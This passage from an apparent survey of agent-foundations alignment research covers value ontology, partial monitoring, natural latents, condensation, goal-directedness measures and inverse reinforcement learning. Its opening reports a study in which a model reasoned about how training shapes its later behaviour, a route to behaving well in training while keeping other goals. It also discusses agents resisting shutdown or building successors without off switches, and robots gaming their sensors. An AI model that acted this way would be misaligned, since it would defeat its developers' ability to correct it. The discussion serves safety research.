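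An AI system may also be able to protect its goals without access to its own code, by influencing how its developers train it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of the necessary reasoning in GLM-5.3, a Chinese large language model. Højmark and Newman found them while reviewing standard tests for Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and pursue those goals afterwards. Højmark and Newman suspect that this habit came from the model's reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. Their examples show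 that a model can think about its own training, but not that GLM-5.3 has stable goals or has succeeded in protecting them.

Developers therefore want an agent that keeps its goals when it rewrites itself but lets people correct them. Demski and colleagues describe the second property as trust in the other direction, in which the AI does not want to interfere when a person tries to modify it or shut it down. Their theorems do not guarantee this, because they show only that an agent has no reason to change itself.

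An agent's willingness to accept correction also has to carry over to each successor it builds. Suppose the repair robot doesn't mind having an off switch but doesn't value it either. If it builds a helper and leaves out the switch to save a part, the developers can still turn off the robot, but not the helper.

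## Values about things the agent does not observe

A repair robot that keeps its goal through every rewrite is of little use if the goal refers to the wrong thing. If the goal is for its sensors to read "dry", the robot could succeed by covering them. Its developers wanted the goal to be about the leaks themselves, including leaks behind walls that no sensor would detect.

Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. She may never find out whether it worked. Standard theory cannot represent her goal, because it rewards agents only for what they observe. This gap is the problem of value ontology, one of the five problems on Kosoy's list. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world or a utility function is expressed in.

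### Why the expected value is not a good substitute

The obvious fix is to score each series of observations by what it implies about the hidden quantity:

substitute utility of the observations = expected true utility, given those observations

Every policy has the same expected utility as before, so a Bayes-optimal agent would act the same way. However, regret changes.

Suppose a sealed box contains a lamp, and the agent earns 1 for every round the lamp is on. In each round, the agent sets a switch up or down. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on when the switch is up, and under the other, it is on when the switch is down. Nothing the agent observes depends on the lamp. There are no traps, because the agent can always move the switch back.

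In every round, the agent's choice is wrong under one of the two hypotheses, so its regrets under them add up to T over T rounds. No policy can therefore have sublinear regret under both. The regrets also added up to T for the agent that had to make one irreversible choice. This agent can choose again every round, but it learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose the agent gives "up" a weight of 0.7. The substitute utility is 0.7 for each round with the switch up and 0.3 for each round with it down. An agent that always chooses "up" scores 0.7 × T. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would score no more, because both hypotheses predict the same observations and so give the same substitute scores. The regret is therefore zero, but if "down" is right, the lamp never comes on.

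*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds two problems. First, efficient learning requires assumptions about the utility function, and a simple function of the number of malaria cases may be very complicated when rewritten as a function of what Alice reads in the news. Second, agents with different sensors have different observations, so a theory of this kind cannot express the claim that an AI and its user want the same thing.

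### Rewards on hidden states

Kosoy proposes describing an ontology as a partly specified process. The process has hidden states, a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and credal sets that limit how the state can start and change. For malaria, a state could consist of the number of infected people and the number of cases clinics report. The agent observes only the reports, but its reward depends on the infections.

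A hypothesis can have far more detailed states than the ontology, including mosquitoes and rainfall, provided that it respects the ontology's limits and includes a translation from each of its states to a state of the ontology. The agent can then apply one goal to many different models of the world, and regret can be measured by the true hidden reward.

Whether the agent can learn depends on what it can find out about that reward. Learning theorists have studied the simplest version of this question, without states, under the name partial monitoring. In these games, each action produces feedback that may not reveal the reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed a classification of all games with finitely many actions and outcomes in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018). In each game, worst-case regret grows at one of four rates. These rates already had names, which *An Adaptive Algorithm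 for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts. To illustrate the rates, suppose each switch position turns the lamp on with some unknown probability.

| Type of game | Regret over T rounds | Version with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One position is certain to be at least as good as the other |
| Easy | about √T | The agent sees the lamp in every round |
| Hard | about T^(2/3) | The agent has to give up a round's reward to look into the box |
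| Hopeless | proportional to T | The box never opens |

In the hard game, an agent that looks n times loses about n in reward by looking. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√n, which can lose it another T/√n over the remaining rounds. The total loss is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the agent looks 10,000 times and has a regret of about 20,000, compared with 1,000 in the easy game. Extending the classification to environments with states is one of Kosoy's open research directions.

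An ontology can also be wrong about the observations themselves. If the malaria ontology limits how fast reported cases can rise, a sudden epidemic could produce reports that the ontology rules out. Kosoy sees no reason why assumptions made only to state a goal should be true of the world, and therefore looks for undogmatic ontologies, which are compatible with every possible sequence of observations.

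Useless undogmatic ontologies are easy to find. If the reports may be completely unrelated to the infections, the ontology rules out no reports, but the agent cannot learn to pursue its goal, as with the sealed lamp. If the goal depends only on the reports, the agent can learn to pursue it, but the goal is no longer about infections. Kosoy wants undogmatic ontologies with a goal that agents can learn to pursue when there are no traps and that does not reduce to a reward on observations. Examples exist, including some with finitely many states, but there is still no general description of them.

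### Goals that an experiment can check

The 2019 essay rules out cases like the sealed lamp by letting the reward depend only on differences between states that some experiment could reveal. Under some mild conditions, Kosoy proved that for every such reward function there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an estimate of the current reward that is correct on average.

An agent may destroy what it values by observing it. In Kosoy's example, an agent that wants paperclips operates machinery inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore look occasionally while it is learning and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

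Kosoy also proved a regret bound for a special case in which the agent sees the full state but does not know how the reward depends on it. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The algorithm alternates between acting on a hypothesis, drawn at random according to the weight the algorithm gives it, and running the experiment that measures the reward.

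This approach has trouble with an agent's own destruction. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save a person only by stepping in front of a bullet. Once it is destroyed it observes nothing, so by the essay's definition the future in which the person lives and the future in which the person dies are the same state, and the robot cannot prefer one to the other. Kosoy suggests adding a trusted adviser, as in delegative reinforcement learning, whose actions would show the robot when a sacrifice is worthwhile. Such a robot should also help its adviser to shut it down. It would consult the adviser before building a helper, because that step may be irreversible, and this might ensure that the helper can be shut down too. None of this has been proved yet.

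### Futures about which a hypothesis predicts nothing

AIXI has a similar difficulty with futures it cannot describe. Some programs in its prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. This matters little if the agent only adds up rewards. Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to utility functions that score whole histories in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and had to decide how to score a history that breaks off.

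One interpretation is that the agent has died. Another is that the hypothesis makes no further predictions and anything could happen next. Wyeth and Hutter study the second interpretation using an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation, as in infra-Bayesianism.

The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the agent receives it. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and a reward in round t is multiplied by 1/2^t.

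| When the history breaks off | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dead and earns nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| Anything may follow, and the agent assumes the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

In the second row, even the worst continuation earns 1 per round, so the agent takes the risk. If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation earns 0 and the two interpretations agree. If all rewards are negative, they differ again, because an agent that equates silence with death would prefer silence, while an agent that assumes the worst would gain nothing from it.

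Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of a history almost determines its utility. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button in round t, it always does better by waiting one more round. Wyeth and Hutter also found that the worst-case value is easier to approximate by computer. But they know of no strong argument that the agent has died when a program stops producing output, and they accept that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

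Their utility functions can express many more goals than a reward signal can, but they still depend only on the agent's actions and observations. A leak behind a wall therefore changes the utility only if it eventually affects what the agent observes.

### When the model of the world is replaced

A goal about hidden states depends on the ontology that describes them, and a learning agent may replace its ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an ontological crisis when the agent's goal is not well defined in the new ontology. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer well defined.

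The repair robot could have the same problem. It starts with a model in which a pipe either leaks or does not, then learns a molecular model in which a few molecules escape from every pipe. Its utility function has not changed, so the robot has passed every test of reflective stability, but the function no longer determines which pipes to fix.

De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old model, and then applying the old utility function. The method searches for two translations, one in each direction, that make each model match the other's observations and the effects of each action as closely as possible.

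In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best translation in ten runs matched the ends with the ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position became an almost even mixture of the old second and third positions. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, it would value the new fourth position at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5.

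De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and requires too much computation for large ones. The method preserves predictions, but that may not be enough to preserve a goal. Suppose a box that never opens contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and the agent wants the diamond. Both possibilities lead to the same observations forever, so a translation that swaps them scores as well as the correct one.

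### Concepts that another mind must also have

If every good model of the world contained some of the same concepts, a goal stated in those concepts could keep its meaning when the model changed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee such shared concepts. A latent is a variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed itself.

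Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once L is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
2. Redundancy: L can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, two distant portions of gas in the same container have the same temperature, which can be measured in either portion. Once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one portion provide no information about the positions of those in the other.

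Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be read from either X₁ or X₂, so it belongs to what they have in common, all of which has to pass through Bob's latent. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be computable from each of them.

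In the robot's case, X₁ could be the pressure in a pipe and X₂ the dampness of the wall around it. If either one is enough to determine the size of the leak, and they are correlated only because of the leak, then the size of the leak is a natural latent. A molecular model that predicts pressure and dampness just as well, and accounts for their correlation, must contain information about which pipes leak.

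Exact natural latents are rare, because they require a quantity that each part determines exactly on its own. For example, height and weight are correlated, but neither determines a common cause exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove that their results also hold approximately. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Either batch is almost always enough to tell which side the other favoured, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). Any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side a batch favoured.

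### Sorting information into concepts

A natural latent is a single concept shared by all the observations, but a model of the world needs many concepts at different levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such systems of concepts. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the less text fetched in total, the better.

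Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 70 pages, and both also need the same 30 pages on differential equations.

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One per subject, each with its own copy of the equations | 100 | 200 |
| A single notebook with everything | 170 | 170 |
| One per subject, plus one for the equations | 100 | 170 |

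The third arrangement is best for every combination of questions, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. A condensation is perfect if no combination of questions requires reading more information than is needed to answer it. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same material must correspond, in that each concept, together with the more general concepts above it, contains the same information in both. Gillen and Chiang show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

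Perfect condensation is hard to achieve because each observation must reveal all the concepts above it, and one point from a cluster, for example, gives only a rough idea of the cluster's centre. Demski notes that some material has no good condensation, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. The version for individual strings has a further flaw, which Gillen describes in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*. A random string of 1,000 bits in which 70% are 1s compresses to about 881 bits, but if each bit has its own notebook, the notebooks need at least 1,000 bits in total.

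*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, July 2026) sets out what the theory still needs. A weaker standard, almost perfect condensation, requires only that a concept can be worked out from a large enough group of the observations it affects. For example, suppose each observation is the sum of rolling two dice from a large collection of biased dice. No single sum reveals a die's bias, but many sums together do. Eisenstat outlines a theorem for this case but does not fully state or prove it. If the concepts in two such systems affect sufficiently different sets of observations, the concepts in one match those in the other one to one. Otherwise, each concept in one system is determined by a small group of concepts in the other.

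Eisenstat considers the dice artificial and wants more realistic examples. Pictures may not provide them. Someone who sees all of a tree except one large branch may misjudge the tree's overall shape, so "tree" and "branch" are not separate enough for a one-to-one match.

Different summaries of a random walk can agree in a looser sense. Suppose a price goes up or down at random every minute. One person summarises its history by recording the price at the start of each month, then adding prices for dates in between. Another does the same but begins with mid-month prices. Their monthly prices differ, but a few entries from one summary, including some of the added ones, roughly determine each monthly price in the other. It is an open question whether closer agreement is possible.

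### Would a goal keep its meaning?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that minds share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and separately trained networks often develop similar ones. But the things people value may not be among these shared concepts. A natural latent has to leave clear traces in at least two places, and one person's hidden grief may leave hardly any. A commenter on Demski's review also doubted that the theory would apply to a distant future in which almost everything of value is computation.

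The theorem on natural latents also assumes that both models make the same predictions, but an AI usually adopts a new model because it predicts better. The old concept is then guaranteed to carry over only where the old model was already right.

Approximation causes a different problem. Nearly all of Carol's 0.058 bits come from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of cases. For these coins, the two batches often disagree. An agent that could choose the coin, and had a reason to choose a nearly fair one, would make these rare cases common, and the small average error would no longer indicate how large its error is.

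The repair robot could do this by accident. If its new model represents leaks by the dampness of the wall, it will agree with its developers about every pipe it has seen so far. It may then discover that heating the wall is easier than fixing the pipe. The wall would dry while the pressure kept falling, so dampness and pressure would no longer indicate the same leak. Before the robot acts on a new model, its developers need to know which part of that model has replaced "leak", and whether the two still match in situations the robot could bring about. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists for the situations its assumptions cover, and people still have to find it.

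## Recognising agents and inferring what they want

The repair robot's developers know which goal they wrote into it. But nobody wrote down a person's goals, and any goals a trained neural network has are not stated in its code. An observer must first decide whether such a system is trying to do anything, and then infer what from its behaviour. Kosoy calls this subject descriptive agent theory in a list of key problems.

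### Scoring a policy by the reward it earns

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by essentially the same weighted average of reward that AIXI maximises:

intelligence of π = the sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the total reward V is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. A chess program scores poorly because it does well in only one kind of environment.

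In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy names two weaknesses. The first is that the score depends on the programming language used to measure K. This choice usually matters little, but here it can completely determine the result. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that some languages make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

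For example, suppose choosing left earns 0.5 in every round, but choosing right even once reduces the reward to 0 forever. Someone could design a language in which random bits produce this environment 99% of the time and otherwise work as usual. This makes every other program only about seven bits longer. But an AIXI that uses this language expects at least 0.495 per round from always choosing left and at most 0.01 from choosing right. It therefore chooses left forever and never sees evidence that would lead it to choose differently, yet it still gets the highest possible score.

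The second weakness is that the agent has to observe the reward, so a robot that is very good at fixing leaks behind walls may get no credit for that skill.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and Fox, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. It models a system that pursues the goal with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible, then compares this model's predictions with pure chance. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors, one of which leads to a leak. If it picks that door 90% of the time, the goal of reaching leaks improves the predictions by about 0.53 bits per choice, rising to 1 bit if it always picks that door.

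One can also compute the measure by searching a class of utility functions for the most predictive one. The result then depends on the class. A robot that never acts randomly gets the top score if the class includes a function that rewards exactly what it does.

### What good performance implies about structure

Some theorems start from the fact that a system performs well and derive what it must know. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved an early one in 2000:

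reduction in uncertainty ≤ best reduction possible without looking + information the action carries about the initial state

Suppose a dial is equally likely to point to any of eight positions, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and a controller can turn it by any number of steps. If the controller turns it without looking, the dial ends up at a random position. To bring the dial to zero every time, the controller must use a different turn for each starting position, so its action must carry 3 bits of information about that position.

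The theorem assumes that success means reducing uncertainty, so a controller that always turned the dial to the most dangerous position would do just as well. The theorem also requires very little structure. The float in a toilet cistern carries information about the water level, but few people would call it an agent.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a stronger result for agents that accept many different goals. It assumes that an agent's chance of achieving any goal in a certain class is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The goals can require up to n successive steps. An observer who knows only such an agent's policy can estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The estimate becomes more accurate as n grows.

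The observer learns these probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky valve opens 70% of the time when the robot strikes it, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer asks the robot to strike the valve 100 times and make it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot has to show at the start which outcome it is attempting. As k increases, a perfect robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 70. Even a robot with δ = 0.5 can choose wrongly only when k is between 68 and 71, so the observer can still tell from its choices that the probability is close to 0.7.

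The theorem requires an environment that has finitely many states, is fully observable and has no traps. It gives no useful bound for agents that look only one step ahead. The paper also shows that these agents don't need a world model. For example, a robot trying to open the valve on the next strike needs to know which tool is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

This result implies that developers cannot build a very general agent that knows nothing about how its actions affect the world, but it doesn't show where in a neural network to find that knowledge. The observer also has to know the agent's goal to work out its beliefs, and an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives reveals nothing about goals of its own.

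### A planner and its exact opposite

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot infer a person's goals from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover R.

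Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea 90% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful AI would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better drink 90% of the time | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee |
| Picks the worse drink 90% of the time | Coffee 0, tea 1 | Tea |
| Picks coffee 90% of the time, whatever the reward | 0 for both | Either |

The three explanations make the same predictions, so watching the person for longer will never change their relative weights. The second explanation negates both the planner and the reward of the first, and every explanation has a counterpart of this kind. If −p is the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

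Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not favour the first explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that produces π is also a description of π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The third explanation is about as short as that program, because its planner is just the policy and its reward is zero, so it is among the simplest. The opposite of the true explanation is also nearly as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. It may even be simpler in a language where "choose the lowest" is a basic instruction and "choose the highest" is not.

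Second, they argue that the true explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and predicting the actions does not require that information.

The first step is a theorem, but the second is an informal argument that might be wrong. The shortest description of the planets' movements separates the laws of physics from the planets' starting positions, and the shortest description of a person might similarly separate goals from planning. The observer would still need a reason to reject the version with two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which actions count as mistakes.

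### Counting the bits that serve a goal

Kosoy disagrees that behaviour is too little to go on, and proposes the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). It treats every agent as maximising expected utility, with more or less success, and measures how much of the policy's complexity the goal accounts for. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* the formula is

g(π) = the highest value, over U and M, of K(π′) − K(U, M)

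Here U is a computable utility function, and M is a programming language, which determines the agent's Solomonoff prior. The policy π′ is the simplest one that achieves at least as much expected utility as π under that prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of U and M together.

Suppose the shortest description of a good chess program takes 10,000 bits, and no simpler program plays as well.

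| Proposed goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Description of goal and prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 10,000 bits | 600 bits | 9,400 |
| Do exactly what this program does | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 0 |
| Lose at chess | 100 bits | 600 bits | −500 |

The contrived goal fails because describing it takes as many bits as describing the program. The opposite goal fails because a much simpler program that always makes the first legal move would lose more often.

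ADAM therefore rejects the explanation with two minus signs, but only because it assumes that agents tend to get what they want. This is arguably a mild normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

Kosoy reports four properties of the measure:

1. AIXI's score is infinite.
2. A computable policy's score is at most about K(π), so the score is roughly the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency.
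3. There are computable policies with scores as high as one likes, in which nearly all the bits contribute.
4. Changing the language used to measure K changes the score by at most a constant.

The fourth property avoids the first weakness of the Legg–Hutter measure. A language that makes AIXI choose left forever is now only one candidate for M, and its description lowers the score.

The second property reveals a flaw, which is that a short program can't score highly however well it plays. A program that finds the best action by searching through every possible future is very short. If it takes 1,500 bits, its score can't be much above 1,500, while a clumsier program with a large table of memorised openings could score more. Kosoy therefore treats ADAM as a first version and wants to replace K with a measure of complexity that also counts computing time.

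Several basic questions are open. Kosoy conjectures that chance rarely produces agents. Under this conjecture, if a short program builds a policy from coin flips, the policy's expected score should be at most about the program's length. A machine with n states scores at most about n log n, but nobody knows whether any machine comes close to this limit. It is also unknown how large the gaps between possible scores are, and whether a similar definition, based on how rarely a random policy does as well as π, gives the same scores up to a constant.

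### Two goals behind the same behaviour

If the prior is fixed, an observer could infer an agent's goal by finding the utility function with the highest score. This method is useful only if the answer is nearly unique. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, then near any given history, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Functions related in this way express the same preferences.

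The conjecture is false as stated. If AIXI never takes a certain action, reducing the utility of everything that follows that action to zero does not change what AIXI does.

It remains false if utility depends only on observations. Suppose an agent cares about how many rounds k a lamp stays on before it first goes out. Its utility could be 1 − 2^(−k) or 1 − 3^(−k). If pressing a button makes the lamp more likely to stay on, the best policy under either function is to press it every round. But each extra round halves the remaining distance to 1 under the first function and divides it by three under the second, so no rescaling turns one into the other.

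The two functions can lead an AI to different choices once it has options that the original agent lacked. Suppose it can guarantee one more round of light or take a gamble with a 70% chance of two rounds and a 30% chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.525 and the guarantee 0.5 under the first function, while the gamble is worth 0.62 and the guarantee 0.67 under the second.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that other versions of the conjecture might be true. The agent with the button follows a very simple policy, so this example doesn't refute a version restricted to policies with an infinite score.

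### What an observer can learn from a known type of planner

Joar Skalse and co-authors assume the observer has already chosen a model of how people turn goals into behaviour, and ask whether inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can then be trusted. The method is appealing, according to Skalse's introduction to the programme, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, because recordings of ordinary behaviour are far more plentiful than the human ratings that other methods need.

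A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes better actions more often:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value includes later rewards, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher value. With β = 1, someone who picks coffee over tea 90% of the time values coffee about 2.2 more.

Some differences between rewards never affect behaviour. The main example is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

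γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward, where γ is the factor by which the person discounts each round of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the boiler room has a potential of 10, while every other state has 0. Entering the room then earns an extra 9, and leaving it in the next round costs 10. The cost comes one round later, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the bonus.

When the environment, β and γ are known, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, on average over the states that each action can lead to. This is because, if the choice probabilities are equal, an action's values under the two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the current state, and that amount serves as the potential.

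| The observer assumes the person | Differences in reward that remain hidden |
|---|---|
| Chooses by the Boltzmann formula with known β | Potential shaping |
| Can rank all policies from best to worst | Potential shaping and the overall scale |
| Always takes the best action | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

In the first two cases, the observer learns enough to choose between any two policies on the person's behalf. In the third, the observer might see the person choose coffee over tea and tea over water, but still not know whether the person would swap a cup of tea for an even chance of coffee or water.

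### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Skalse also wants to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. If it doesn't, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning.

Making this question precise requires a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. If a reward function assigns 0.001 to coffee and 0 to tea, swapping the two numbers changes each by only 0.001 but reverses the preference, whereas raising coffee to 1,000 is a much larger change that leaves the preference the same.

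Skalse and co-authors remove the part of each reward that potential shaping could have added, rescale both rewards to the same size, and measure the difference. In the example, the distance is zero between the two rewards that favour coffee and as large as possible between opposite preferences. They prove that such a distance d gives both upper and lower bounds on regret. A policy change that improves one reward can lower the other by at most a constant times d, as a share of that other reward's full range, and some such change lowers it by at least a smaller constant times d.

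Some errors in the model are harmless by this standard. If the observer assumes that β is 2 when it is 1, all the differences in value it infers will be half their true size, which does not change which policy is best.

Errors in predicting someone's choices are more serious when the person chooses almost at random. If coffee is worth 0.001 more than tea and β is 1, the person picks coffee 50.025% of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the predicted frequency can reverse the inferred preference. The person may still care a great deal about the outcome, since people also choose almost at random when they do not understand their options.

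A wrong discount factor can be even worse, however small the error. Suppose the person's true factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. If the observer assigns the boiler room a potential of 1,000, it can add 910 for entering the room and subtract 1,000 for leaving it, and the reward will fit the person's behaviour as well as before. But at the true factor the terms no longer cancel. Every round in the boiler room earns an extra (0.91 − 0.90) × 1,000 = 10, so an AI that maximised this reward might never leave. A learning algorithm that preferred small rewards would probably not choose this one, so the example shows only that a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee a good reward.

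People may not discount by a constant percentage. In the earlier example with hyperbolic discounting, the robot planned an overhaul but did the quick repair when the day came. An observer who assumed a constant percentage would have to treat one of these choices as a mistake, and would infer a different goal depending on which choice they treated that way.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse thinks that with more researchers, one to three years could be enough to develop a mathematical theory of how to specify goals for AI systems. Skalse also says that this theory would not help with systems that learn a different goal from the one in their reward function, which may be the bigger problem.

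### Physicalist superimitation

Kosoy has a proposal for using a theory of agents to build an aligned AI, called physicalist superimitation and later renamed computational superimitation. A superimitator receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals, but much more successfully. For each of its hypotheses about the universe, the AI would:

1. Find the agents. Infra-Bayesian physicalism determines which programs the universe is running, and ADAM determines which of them are agents.
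2. Identify the user. For example, the AI could start in a room with one person, who sees everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. No other agent would affect the AI, and be affected by it, so quickly and directly.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function from the user's program.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own version of the user. An extension would add bargaining between these possible users.

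Because the user is a program in this theory, the AI can also consider what the user would do in situations that never arose. It considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by making them easier to please.

In its basic form, superimitation may not let an AI outperform the agent it observes. An observer can probably infer a goal exactly only if the agent pursues it perfectly, and nobody can improve on a perfect agent. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the gains from better planning. Kosoy therefore wants the theory to include the AI's advantage explicitly, preferably as a faster computer that can run programs the user could not.

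### Do people have utility functions?

Critics of expected utility object that people do not maximise anything, in which case they have no utility function for an AI to find. Kosoy replies that when people learn about their irrational choices, they usually recognise them as irrational and change them if it is worth the effort. This suggests that the choices come from limited information, limited thinking time or noise rather than from what people want.

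Kosoy also argues that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. This assumption may be only approximately true, just as the sun's centre of mass is only approximately defined because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers still use the centre of mass without trouble. If people turn out to consist of several agents, or to have preferences that change over time, Kosoy would extend the theory once the simple version is well understood.

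The comparison with the sun works because the uncertainty is tiny compared with the distances astronomers calculate. Nobody has shown that uncertainty about values is similarly small. The two utility functions for the lamp both fit everything the agent did but differed on the first new gamble. A powerful AI would have many new options where such differences could appear.

### What remains to be proved

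*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can start from those beliefs and then gather more evidence, so it does not have to share the user's mistakes. But the superimitation protocol is still informal, and nobody has proved that it meets this definition.

To prove that the AI has the right goal, researchers would need a version of ADAM that works for agents with limited computing power, and a version of the uniqueness conjecture that is true. They would also have to decide whether to model the user as a Cartesian or a physicalist agent. To prove that the AI has suitable beliefs, they would need the conjecture that physicalist agents with shared evidence come to agree to be true, and a reason to think it applies to people. They would still need an algorithm that can approximate the whole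 procedure on a real computer.

Identifying the user also depends on practical details, such as the minimum agency score the developers set. If it is too low, the AI might serve a fly that was in the room. Kosoy's definition does not require corrigibility, the willingness to accept corrections, because Kosoy considers it an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise. An AI that had picked the wrong user would therefore have no built-in reason to let its developers fix the mistake.

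## Does alignment need a theory of agents?

AI developers already train systems without the missing proofs. They test each system, correct the faults they find, and use what they learned to train the next one. If this process is reliable enough, alignment may not need a theory of agents.

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, describes a group of researchers who doubt it. They think substantive progress on alignment is unlikely until someone answers basic questions about agency, such as how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* supports a similar view with three main claims:

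1. Experiments on today's systems do not by themselves show how stronger systems will behave.
2. With a theory, developers could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, and would then only have to check the assumptions.
3. If an AI has an aspect of agency that nobody understands, it is probably misaligned.

### What experiments can predict

The bridge-designing agent illustrates the first claim. Its chance of finding a design that would pass inspection and later collapse rose from 0.2% with 200 simulations to 65% with 100,000, so tests of the weaker agent gave little warning.

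But developers can test at several scales. The chance of a bad design is about 2% with 2,000 simulations and 18% with 20,000. A developer who ran 1,000 tests at each scale would see about 20 bad designs at the smaller scale and about 180 at the larger, and could predict serious trouble at 100,000 simulations without any theory of agents.

This trend holds only while the agent keeps searching the same way. If it learned which designs were worth simulating, the risk could jump even if it ran no more simulations than before, and the earlier tests would not help predict when. Kosoy still values experiments, and expects them to be much more informative when combined with a theory, even one that makes no numerical predictions on its own.

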